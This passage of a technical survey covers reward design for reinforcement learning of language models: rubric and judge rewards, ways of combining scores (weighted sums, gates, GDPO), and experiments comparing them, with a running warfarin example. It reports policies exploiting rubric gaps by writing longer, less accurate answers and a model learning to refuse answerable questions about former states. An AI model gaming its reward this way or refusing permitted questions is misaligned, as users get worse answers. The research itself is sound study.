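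The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length.

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6 percent depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. A rubric can penalise only the errors that its author foresaw, such as calling a single tablet of ibuprofen harmless.

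The instructions for the judges without a rubric may have made the reversal larger. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer, which favours the original model's shorter answers. Another limitation is that all the judges were language models. The drop in factual correctness is still hard to dismiss, because the number of incorrect claims rose as the answers grew longer.

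A stronger training judge helped here too. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. But neither a stronger judge nor random dropout can add criteria that are missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for what an answer should avoid, or updating the rubrics during training, but did not test either.

### When a judge rejects correct answers

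Judges also reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how both kinds of error spread to questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

A judge's isolated errors hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, or 9 percent of the original. The policy had memorised the wrong answers one at a time. An experiment with an artificial judge that accepted an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers confirmed this. After training, the judge accepted about 84 percent of the policy's wrong answers to training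 questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

Errors about the form of an answer did spread to new questions. When a judge rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to those questions in all eight runs. Length and layout don't depend on the question, so a policy can carry them over to any prompt.

Errors about a whole category of questions spread too. At its default setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to say "I don't know". The researchers therefore made the judge stricter, until it accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, it accepted an answer only if it gave a probability above 0.98 that the answer was correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

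Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training set. After 120 steps, it answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of them, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but continued to name the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had declined to answer.

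To test whether so few verdicts could be responsible, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. Llama refused 31 percent of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85 percent when four were, and 97 percent when all were. They repeated the test with a more lenient copy that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Changing the 12 verdicts then raised refusals from 5 to 90 percent.

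The trained model could be more extreme than its judge. One judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. The model trained with that judge refused 89 percent of questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day ones. A model doesn't have the judge's verdict on a new question, but it can recognise the kind of question, so it learned something close to a rule of refusing questions about former states and answering those about present-day ones.

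The usual measurements did not reveal the problem. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with random rejections until they said "I don't know" as often as the models trained by judges. Out of 100 new questions, the comparison models refused 26.6 that they had been able to answer, and the judge-trained models refused 25.5. Accuracy and abstention averaged over all questions were therefore almost the same, even though the two groups differed in which questions they refused.

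A jury of five judges did not prevent it either. Its majority vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the two trained models then refused to answer 85 and 95 percent of the questions about former-state capitals. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but these judges made the same ones. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases.

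Before training, a developer can look for such categories by having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question. After training, the developer can count refusals by kind of question too.

Yue and Vance also tested a reward that needs no judge. They had the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, the resulting models' average score across six combinations of model and dataset was within 0.2 points (out of 100) of the average for models trained with the real answer key. The models trained without the real key refused only 9 and 11 percent of the former-state capitals. In one of the six combinations, the score was 3.4 points lower because the model was often confidently wrong.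 Requiring 27 matching answers solved this, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers.

Matching answers are much harder to count when each answer is a page of advice about warfarin than when it is the name of a city. It is also unknown whether categories disappear in the same way when models write open-ended answers. Yue and Vance tried to find out with a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in any category, so the experiment could not answer the question.

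## Combining the two kinds of score in one reward

Developers who use both fixed rules and a judge have to turn several scores into one number. How they do this determines how much of one quality a policy can trade for another.

The clear answer and the rambling answer to the warfarin question both pass every fixed check. A third answer reads better than either and gets the judge's highest score, but the policy wrote it without looking up the two drugs and named only two of the four warnings. On the fixed checks, it scores 1 for format, 0 for tool use and 0.5 for safety recall, an average of 0.5.

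| Answer | Rule score | Judge score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rambling | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Polished | 0.5 | 1.0 |

### Weighted sums

The usual method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$R = w\, s_{\text{rule}} + (1-w)\, s_{\text{judge}}$$

With equal weights, the clear answer gets a reward of 0.95, the polished one 0.75 and the rambling one 0.60. If *w* rises above about 0.62, the rambling answer gets a higher reward than the polished one.

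Summing the scores lets the policy trade one for another. Leaving out one of the four warnings lowers safety recall by 0.25, which lowers the rule score by a third of that and the reward by only about 0.04. A judge score 0.08 higher, less than one point on a ten-point scale, makes up for the loss. A developer who considers every warning essential probably did not intend the policy to omit one in exchange for slightly better prose.

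The weights alone don't determine how much each signal matters. GRPO uses only the differences within a group, and for a sum these are

$$R_i - \text{mean}(R) = \sum_k w_k \left(s_{ik} - \text{mean}(s_k)\right)$$

where *s*<sub>ik</sub> is answer *i*'s score on signal *k*. Like a constant judge score, a check that every answer passes therefore contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The range of each score matters too. In ToolRL, correctness spans six points and format only one, so with equal weights the largest possible difference in correctness counts six times as much.

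OpenAI used a weighted sum for safety training in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and added a score for following rules about refusals:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

Despite the method's name, a language model assesses the answer against the rules. Most of the φ values are the model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". The others combine these estimates into broader classes, such as an ideal answer or one with disallowed content.

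The researchers fitted the weights to data. For each prompt they generated four answers whose correct order they knew. If the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that complied. They then chose the weights that minimised the average of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

over pairs of answers. The expression is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. About 300 prompts per category were enough, and the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

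Members of the research team found that the resulting model avoided disallowed content in 97.3 percent of cases and answered 97.0 percent of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety comparisons avoided disallowed content in every case but answered only 84.7 percent of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, in a smaller model. With weights between −1 and 1, only 2.9 percent of its refusals had the intended style. Multiplying the same weights by ten raised this to 67.5 percent, and fitted weights gave 76.7 percent. The original weights were probably too small relative to the helpfulness score, which has its own scale.

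### Gates and products

A gate removes the trade. The judge's score counts only if the rule score reaches a threshold *t*:

$$R = \begin{cases} s_{\text{judge}} & \text{if } s_{\text{rule}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *t* = 1, the clear answer gets a reward of 0.9, the rambling one 0.2 and the polished one 0. Multiplying the two scores instead penalizes the polished answer less. It gets 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, which is still more than the rambling one gets.

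If a gate gives zero reward for failure and the judge's score can be negative, an answer that passes the gate can receive less reward than one that fails. For example, the rambling answer scored −0.2 under the rubric that penalizes calling a single tablet harmless, so the policy could improve its reward by skipping the lookup and failing the gate. To prevent this, the developer has to set the reward for failure below the judge's lowest possible score.

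In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on two rewards that a program can compute. They trained models on competition maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and a small model was getting almost all of it within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

Under GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed a 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by less than half a percentage point. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards may be part of the reason. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the length weight completely.

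The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 percent. Before training, accuracy was 55.4 percent and 85.6 percent of answers were overlong. Lowering the length weight also had a more predictable effect under this rule, as each reduction left fewer answers within the limit.

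### A penalty that adapts to the group

A fixed penalty for failing a check may be too small to outweigh a high judge score. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, calculate a new penalty for each group in their method for creative writing. A learned reward model scores the writing. A language model checks whether the text meets every constraint, such as a word limit, so this check is not an intrinsic signal, though a program could do part of the job. The penalty is just large enough to put every answer that breaks a constraint below the group's average:

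$$\delta = \frac{n}{n-k}\left(r_{\max} + \gamma - \text{mean}(r)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *k* is the number that break a constraint, *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest writing score among those *k*, and γ is how far below the new average that score must fall. In the researchers' example, three answers score 8, 8 and 3 for writing, and one of the 8s breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, the penalty is 1.5 × (8 + 1 − 6.33) = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5.

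The answer that broke the constraint now has a negative advantage, but the dull answer that met every constraint has a more negative one. That order may be reasonable if the constraint is a word limit, but a developer might want the opposite if the answer left out a warning about bleeding. The formula also fails when every answer breaks a constraint, because *n* − *k* is then zero. The researchers discard such groups, as well as groups whose writing scores are all very high or all very low, and sample new prompts.

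Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with this method instead of a plain average of the two scores raised its WritingBench score from 7.13 to 7.93. It also raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 84.0 to 86.7 percent. Without the rule for discarding groups, the writing score was 7.34, so most of the gain in writing seems to come from choosing better groups to train on. Instruction following was slightly better without that rule, at 87.1 percent, which is good evidence that the penalty itself helps.

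On 200 writing tasks, people preferred the new method's text to that of a model trained only on writing scores in 45.5 percent of cases, and to that of the model trained on the plain average in 33.5 percent. The remaining cases include ties as well as losses, so these shares don't show the size of the lead. Liao and colleagues call both results substantial wins, but 33.5 percent is weak support for that unless most of the other cases were ties. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75 percent, which matches neither comparison.

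### A judge that adjusts a checked verdict

A judge's score can also multiply a reward for a correct verdict. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to decide whether a user's message violates each of several policies, sometimes with written reasoning. A label determines whether the verdict is right, and a judge rates the reasoning from 1 to 5.

For a correct verdict that needed reasoning, the multiplier runs from 0.5 for the worst reasoning to 1.5 for the best. For a wrong verdict, it never falls below 1. A reward of −1.25 stays at −1.25 if the reasoning is excellent and falls to −1.875 if it is terrible. Applying the correct-verdict multiplier here would penalize good reasoning more than bad, and reversing it would let fluent reasoning soften the penalty.

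They also cap the multiplier at 1 when the model would have reached the right verdict without reasoning. Correctly skipping the reasoning earns 1.0. Without the cap, a well-written but needless explanation could earn up to 1.5, so the policy would learn to explain everything.

A medical assistant could use the same arrangement if the answer key listed whether each pair of drugs is safe to combine. An answer that wrongly called warfarin and ibuprofen safe together would then get the full penalty, however highly the judge scored its writing.

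### One score that dominates

A developer can keep the sum but give one score so much weight that the others matter only when answers are level on it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this for open-ended science questions, in a project they call Dr. SCI. Each question has a reference answer and an average of 14.5 rubric criteria. A small language model checks the final answer and each criterion:

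$$R = \frac{w_{\text{ans}}\, z_{\text{ans}} + \sum_k w_k z_k}{w_{\text{ans}} + \sum_k w_k}$$

Each *z* is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the final answer has the dominant weight. The researchers say that meeting part of the rubric cannot make up for a wrong final answer. That is guaranteed only if *w*<sub>ans</sub> exceeds the sum of all the other weights. If the rubric weights total 10 and the final answer has a weight of 12, a correct answer that meets no rubric criteria scores 12/22, or 0.55, and a wrong answer that meets all of them scores 0.45. If the final answer's weight were 6, the wrong answer would score 0.63 and the correct one 0.38.

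The finished 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, but the project also changed the supervised training and the order of the questions, so this score alone does not measure how much the reward helped.

If the rule score counts four times as much as the judge's for the warfarin question, the clear answer earns 0.98, the rambling one 0.84 and the polished one 0.60. The average is about 0.81, so the rambling answer gets a positive advantage although it calls a single tablet harmless. The rules don't cover that statement, and the judge's score, which does reflect it, has too little weight to make the advantage negative. At this ratio, a higher judge score can also offset a missing warning. One missing warning lowers the rule score by a twelfth, so the ratio would have to exceed 12 to rule this out.

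When every answer in a group passes the dominant check, only the other scores differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales even small differences up to the usual size. The policy can then learn from the judge without losing what it learned about passing the check.

### Normalising each signal separately

The constructions described so far combine the scores first and let GRPO normalise the result. Liu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, reversed the order in January 2026. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), turns each signal into its own advantages and then adds them:

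$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{s_{ik} - \text{mean}(s_k)}{\text{std}(s_k)}$$

A further normalisation across the whole training batch keeps the advantages at a similar size however many signals there are.

In this example, two groups each contain two answers, and two binary signals record whether the policy looked up the drugs and whether it named all four warnings. In each group, the worse answer fails both checks. The better answer passes one in the first group and both in the second, so the totals are (0, 1) and (0, 2).

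- GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.5 from the first group's totals and divides by a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives −1 and +1. In the second group the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, which also gives −1 and +1. Passing two checks earns no more than passing one.
- GDPO gives −1 and +1 for each signal that differs and 0 for each signal that is level. The first group has one signal that differs, so its advantages are −1 and +1. The second has two, so its advantages are −2 and +2.

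The paper reports these advantages as ±0.71 and ±1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation, which for two answers is √2 times the population standard deviation. The second group's advantages are still twice as large as the first's.

Another of the paper's examples does not work as described. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one signal and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so all three totals are 1. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, and the model learns nothing from these answers. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but this is true only for each signal separately. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added.

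The table compares the four constructions on the warfarin answers, treating the rule score as a single signal and leaving out GDPO's final batch step.

| Construction | Clear | Rambling | Polished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sum | 1.28 | −1.16 | −0.12 |
| Gate | 1.38 | −0.43 | −0.95 |
| Dominant rule score (4 to 1) | 1.10 | 0.21 | −1.32 |
| Separate normalisation | 1.27 | −0.70 | −0.57 |

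All four favour the clear answer, but they differ in which of the other answers they discourage most. When signals are normalised separately, the number of signals also acts as a hidden weight. If the developer enters tool use and safety recall as two signals instead of averaging them, the polished answer falls to −1.99 and the rambling one rises to 0.01.

On the tool-calling task from ToolRL, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2 to 40.9 percent for a 3-billion one, averaged over five training runs. The rate of correct formatting also rose, from 76.3 to 80.7 percent in the smaller model. In a repeat of the comparison by He and colleagues on a later version of the benchmark, GDPO did better with the smaller model (33.8 against 32.6 percent) but worse with the larger one (35.6 against 36.3).

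### When separate normalisation enlarges noise

If the judge's scores are nearly level and the remaining differences are random, GDPO's division by each signal's own spread turns that randomness into full-sized advantages. He and colleagues show this with a group of four answers, which can be applied to the warfarin question:

| Answer | Names all four warnings | Judge score | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
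| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 0.95 | −0.49 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.58 |

Only answer A names all the warnings, so it gets 1.73 on that signal. The judge's differences of 0.05 become −1.41 for A and +1.41 for B. When GDPO adds the two signals, B scores higher than A, so the policy learns most from an answer that omits a required warning. Summing the scores before normalizing them, as GRPO does, keeps A well ahead of B.

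A sum can fail in a similar way when the useful signal is small. In another of their examples, one reward is almost at its maximum and varies randomly by 0.03, while the other has just begun to separate the answers by about the same amount. When the two are added, this random variation cancels the useful difference.

Their remedy, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights at every step from each signal's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean:

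$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\text{std}(s_k)}{\text{mean}(s_k)}$$

If the four answers above were the whole batch, the coefficient would be 1.73 for the warnings and 0.04 for the judge. The warnings would get about 98 percent of the weight, and A would lead again.

In ToolRL training, tool correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while the format score was still rising, so SAW moved weight towards format. SAW improved accuracy only slightly. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 33.5 percent under GRPO and from 33.8 to 34.0 percent under GDPO. For the larger model, the changes were 0.1 and 1.0 points respectively. These figures are averages over four evaluation runs, so they don't capture variation between training runs.

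The spread of a score is also an imperfect measure of its usefulness. A judge that scores answers at random has a high coefficient of variation, so SAW would give it more weight. SAW would also reduce the weight of a safety check that nearly every answer passes, because its scores vary little, even though the policy still needs to pass it. SAW lets developers multiply its weights by fixed priorities, which could limit the problem, but they would again have to choose weights.

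### Dividing criteria between code and a judge

Before combining scores, a developer has to decide which criteria go to code and which to a judge. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, do this automatically for each prompt, before the policy has written any answers. The method has two separate branches:

- GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric from the prompt. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points.
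- A smaller model picks out constraints from a fixed list of types, such as word counts, required or forbidden words, the number of paragraphs, and how the text must begin or end. It then turns them into short Python programs. Requirements about meaning, facts or style never become code.

The judge also gives each answer an overall mark from 0 to 10, without the rubric, because an answer can meet separate criteria and still be incoherent. After rescaling every score to between 0 and 1, the reward is

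$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + s_{\text{code}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{overall}}}{2 + \alpha}$$

If a prompt has no constraint that code can check, the code score is dropped and the denominator becomes 1 + α. In training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, so for prompts that do have such a constraint, the code score's weight rises from a third of the reward to half.

For the warfarin question, code would check that the answer has three parts in the right order. The rubric would cover the explanation of the danger and the four warnings, because assessing the warnings depends on their meaning. The method doesn't take the tool log as input, so the developer would have to add a check for it. A missing warning would lower the rubric score only by that warning's share, and a developer who wanted a stricter rule would need to build one.

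The code score is the share of checks passed, so failing the only check on a prompt removes between a third and a half of the reward, while failing one of five removes at most a tenth. How much a word limit matters therefore depends on how many other constraints the prompt contains.

The method found an average of 1.78 constraints per prompt across about 5,000 instruction-following prompts. The most common constraint was a word or phrase that the answer must contain. The researchers run each program once and ask for up to three rewrites if it fails. This catches programs that crash but not programs that count the wrong thing.

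Weng and colleagues tested the effect of the code checks on 100 prompts where some answers met more constraints than others. They scored the same 16 answers to each prompt ten times, with and without the checks. The top-ranked answer met every constraint 69.5 percent of the time with the checks and 48.0 percent without them. The sign of an answer's advantage changed between repetitions in 11.8 percent of cases with the checks, compared with 18.6 percent without them. Part of the improvement in meeting constraints is expected, because the same programs supplied the reward and measured the result, but the steadier advantages are a real benefit. Even with the checks, about three in ten top-ranked answers broke a constraint, which can happen because the reward is a sum, so a high score on one part can offset a low score on another.

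Adding the code checks to the two model-based scores also raised the scores of a trained 7-billion-parameter policy from 65.7 to 69.2 percent on IFEval and from 58.4 to 59.3 on WritingBench.

The method subtracts the average reward from each reward and multiplies the result by 6. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then give a top advantage of 3, while rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 give a top advantage of 0.3. The method omits GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, which would enlarge the small differences between nearly tied answers. In a test run, the policy improved faster with this method and reached a higher peak.

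Liu and colleagues got a much worse result from the same change. Without the division, their tool-calling model never learned the format, and none of its test outputs had the right structure. The ranges of the scores may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues put every score between 0 and 1, whereas ToolRL's two scores have very different ranges, so without the division, differences in format remain small beside differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch.

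### How developers choose the weights

Most of the weights in these projects, including those in Khosravi and colleagues' medication reward, come from judgement and a little trial and error. Weng and colleagues reduced the weight on the overall mark linearly because they expected the mark to be most useful early in training, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare other schedules. Liao and colleagues compared their adaptive penalty with an equal average but not with other fixed weights, so we don't know whether a better fixed weight would have matched it.

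Fewer papers test the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for length, Mu and colleagues compared fitted weights with two hand-set versions, and Oh and colleagues varied one penalty around its chosen value. In all three cases, a seemingly modest change could have a large effect, or a large change could have almost none. A weight tuned for one judge may not suit another, because the spread of scores differs between judges.

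Fitting the weights to ranked examples, as Mu and colleagues did, lets a developer inspect the examples before training. For the warfarin question, the developer could write pairs of answers that the reward must rank correctly, for example a plain but complete answer above a polished one that omits the bleeding warning. If no set of weights ranks every pair correctly, a weighted sum of those scores is not enough, and the developer needs a gate or another signal.

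### When a gate suits a safety requirement

A gate makes sense when the check is accurate and failing it makes the rest of the answer worthless. The lookup of warfarin and ibuprofen is a good candidate because the log records the call exactly, and advice based on a lookup of the wrong drug should earn no reward, however well it reads. Liao and colleagues make a similar argument about creative writing, and treat a text that meets only some of its constraints as a complete failure.

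The main drawback is lost training signal. If 5 percent of the policy's answers pass, the chance that none of eight passes is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66 percent, so the policy would learn nothing from about two thirds of the groups. Combining several requirements makes this worse. If 80 percent of answers have the right format, 60 percent use the tool correctly and 20 percent name all four warnings, and these successes are independent, fewer than 10 percent meet all three requirements. An answer with three warnings also scores zero, just like an answer with none, so the policy gets no credit for progress.

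A strict gate can also reward a bad answer too strongly. If the rambling answer is the only one of eight to pass, its reward of 0.2 gives it the same advantage an excellent answer would have received in its place.

Inaccurate checks do more damage in a gate than in a sum, because a single missed match cancels the whole reward instead of lowering it by a fraction of a point. At the detection rates Oh and colleagues measured, and assuming each warning is missed independently, their strict text matcher would pass only about 5 percent of complete answers through a gate that requires all four warnings. Their looser matcher would pass about 45 percent, but it would also pass some answers that lack a warning.

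A reasonable compromise for the warfarin assistant is to gate the reward on the tool call and give partial credit for the warnings, weighting each one heavily enough that a higher judge score is unlikely to make up for omitting it. Once most groups contain several complete answers, the developer could add all four warnings to the gate. Supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning can raise the pass rate, so that an early gate leaves fewer groups in which every answer fails. Discarding those groups, as Liao and colleagues do, avoids wasted updates but removes the prompts on which the policy most needs to improve.

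## Experiments that add, remove or replace the judge

The choice between a sum and a gate matters only if the judge's score is worth including. Researchers test this by training the same model with different rewards and comparing the results, but a careless comparison can be biased for or against the judge.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each version should start from the same policy, use the same prompts and get the same training budget, so that only the reward differs. Many projects, including Dr. SCI, also change other parts of the training.

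A training budget can be measured in steps, hours or money. A judge slows each step, so the judge-trained policy gets more computing time if the number of steps is equal and fewer steps if the hours are equal. The result can also depend on the length of the run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, so a comparison at that step would make the judge look better than a comparison at step 450.

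The evaluator should be neither the training judge nor a close relative of it. If the two have the same bias, the evaluator counts the policy's bad habits as improvements:

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{gain in quality} + b \times \text{rise in the favoured feature}$$

Here *b* is the extra score that the evaluator gives an answer for having the feature. Suppose a rule-trained warfarin assistant improves by 0.05 in true quality, while a judge-trained one improves by 0.02 but learns to end 90 percent of its answers with "This answer is complete and accurate". If the evaluator adds 0.1 for that sentence (*b* = 0.1), the measured gains are 0.05 and 0.11, so the judge-trained assistant appears to have improved more than twice as much, although it actually improved less.

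Using a different model as the evaluator may not be enough to avoid bias. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they had the training rubric, but preferred the original model when they didn't, so an evaluator that shares the rubric also shares its gaps. Fixed rules can also be biased, since a policy trained to match keywords has an advantage on a test that counts them.

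### A grader with the same bias as the reward

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards for general questions and writing tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts and changed only the reward:

- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer.
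- BERTScore compares the two texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent meaning.
- A reward model with 3 billion parameters scores the answer without seeing the reference. It learned from 80,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers.
- PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters, reads both texts and predicts a score between 0 and 1, which serves directly as the reward. It learned from 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers had rescaled to the same range.

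The reward model and PrefBERT are trained to assess quality rather than prompted to judge it, so the experiment tests a similar choice. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 of the test prompts on the same scale, without seeing which model had written each one.

| Training reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average length (words) |
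| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the reward model the best of the four, but the human raters put it well below the untrained model. By step 60 its answers filled the 1,024-token limit, and the raters found them verbose. GPT-4 rated these long answers highly even though its instructions listed conciseness among the qualities to consider.

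PrefBERT's lead over word overlap is less certain than Li and colleagues suggest. They say that annotators "strongly prefer" the PrefBERT model, but its average rating is only 0.05 above that of the ROUGE-L model. The win rates they estimated from human judgements are also almost equal, at 17.4 and 17.1 percent among seven models. The share of answers rated 4 or higher differs more, at 51 percent against 42. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three datasets, which range from 3.5 to 3.6. If the dataset ratings are right, its lead in average rating is larger than 0.05.

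### Rule, judge and both in medicine

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, ran the comparison closest to the warfarin case. They trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on medical exam questions without showing it the answer options. Their rule uses a medical vocabulary that assigns one identifier to "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and different identifiers to "heparin" and "warfarin". A program finds the identifiers in the answer and in the reference, and the reward is the F1 score between the two sets. This avoids some of the problems text matching has with paraphrases, but on a labelled sample the program found only 67 percent of the concepts, and 22 percent of the concepts it reported were wrong.

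The judge was a frozen copy of Phi-3-mini. All three versions also included a small penalty for padding and repetition. The table shows averages over three training runs, tested on 500 questions.

| Reward | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge only | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Concept overlap only | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Both | 0.700 | 0.202 |

The untrained model scored 0.560 on exact match. Supervised training on the reference answers reached 0.680, slightly better than training with the judge alone. Adding the rule to the judge raised exact match by 3.3 points, or about 16 questions. Tanna and Jindal say the rule caught substituted drugs that the judge missed, but they report that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

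The name "exact match" is misleading here. Token F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and its reference, and it equals 1 when the two are identical. If 70 percent of answers were identical to their references, the average F1 would be at least 0.7, but it is 0.202. The "exact match" measure probably counts any answer that contains the reference text. If so, part of the rise in token F1 may come from answers having less text around the reference.

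The judge's reward has a more serious problem. The judge assigns a probability to each rating from 0 to 5, and the published formula is

$$r_{\text{judge}} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log_2 6}$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The researchers intended to reward probability concentrated on high ratings, but the formula rewards concentration on any rating. An answer that the judge is certain deserves 0 earns the full reward of 1. If the judge is split evenly between 4 and 5, the entropy is 1 and the reward is only 0.61. If the training code follows the formula, the experiment tested the judge's certainty and says little about its opinion of the answers.

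Correlation with exact match before training did not predict which reward would produce the better policy. On 500 answers from the untrained model, concept overlap correlated better with exact match than the judge's scores did (0.38 against 0.31), but training on overlap alone produced the worse policy. Tanna and Jindal note that incoherent answers early in training often contained no recognisable concepts, which left the policy with nothing to learn from.

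### Judged criteria on top of checked answers

In logic puzzles, a program can check much of the reasoning as well as the answer. *Rubric as Reward*, a different paper from Gunjal and colleagues' similarly named one, uses puzzles that give a set of premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Of the five criteria in its rubric, a program can check the answer, the format and the validity of each step. It tests validity with Z3, software that determines whether a statement follows from others. The other two criteria, whether the reasoning uses the premises and whether it is complete, need judgement.

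The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under five reward conditions that drew on different parts of this range. Accuracy was highest, at 51.8 percent, when the machine-checked criteria were scored separately and given their own weights. That was 6.6 points above the baseline, or 11 more correct answers on a test of only 166 questions. Combining the same checks into a single score worked less well.

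Some conditions also had nearly the same accuracy but quite different scores on the five criteria for reasoning. Training tended to improve the machine-checked qualities and worsen the judged ones, which the study calls an "optimization tax". The judged criteria were therefore useful for detecting a loss, even though the most accurate model was trained without them. *Logic-Verified GRPO*, which uses the same model and puzzle collections, made its rules finer by giving partial credit for each valid step. This made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy, without a judge.

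Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, added a rubric to a reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to answer questions about images, using each of three datasets separately. One version earned reward only for the final answer. The other also earned reward from the rubric for details such as reading a value correctly from a chart. Adding the rubric raised the average score across 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with one dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 with another and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. The model scored 73.5 before this training, so rewarding the final answer alone produced most of the improvement.

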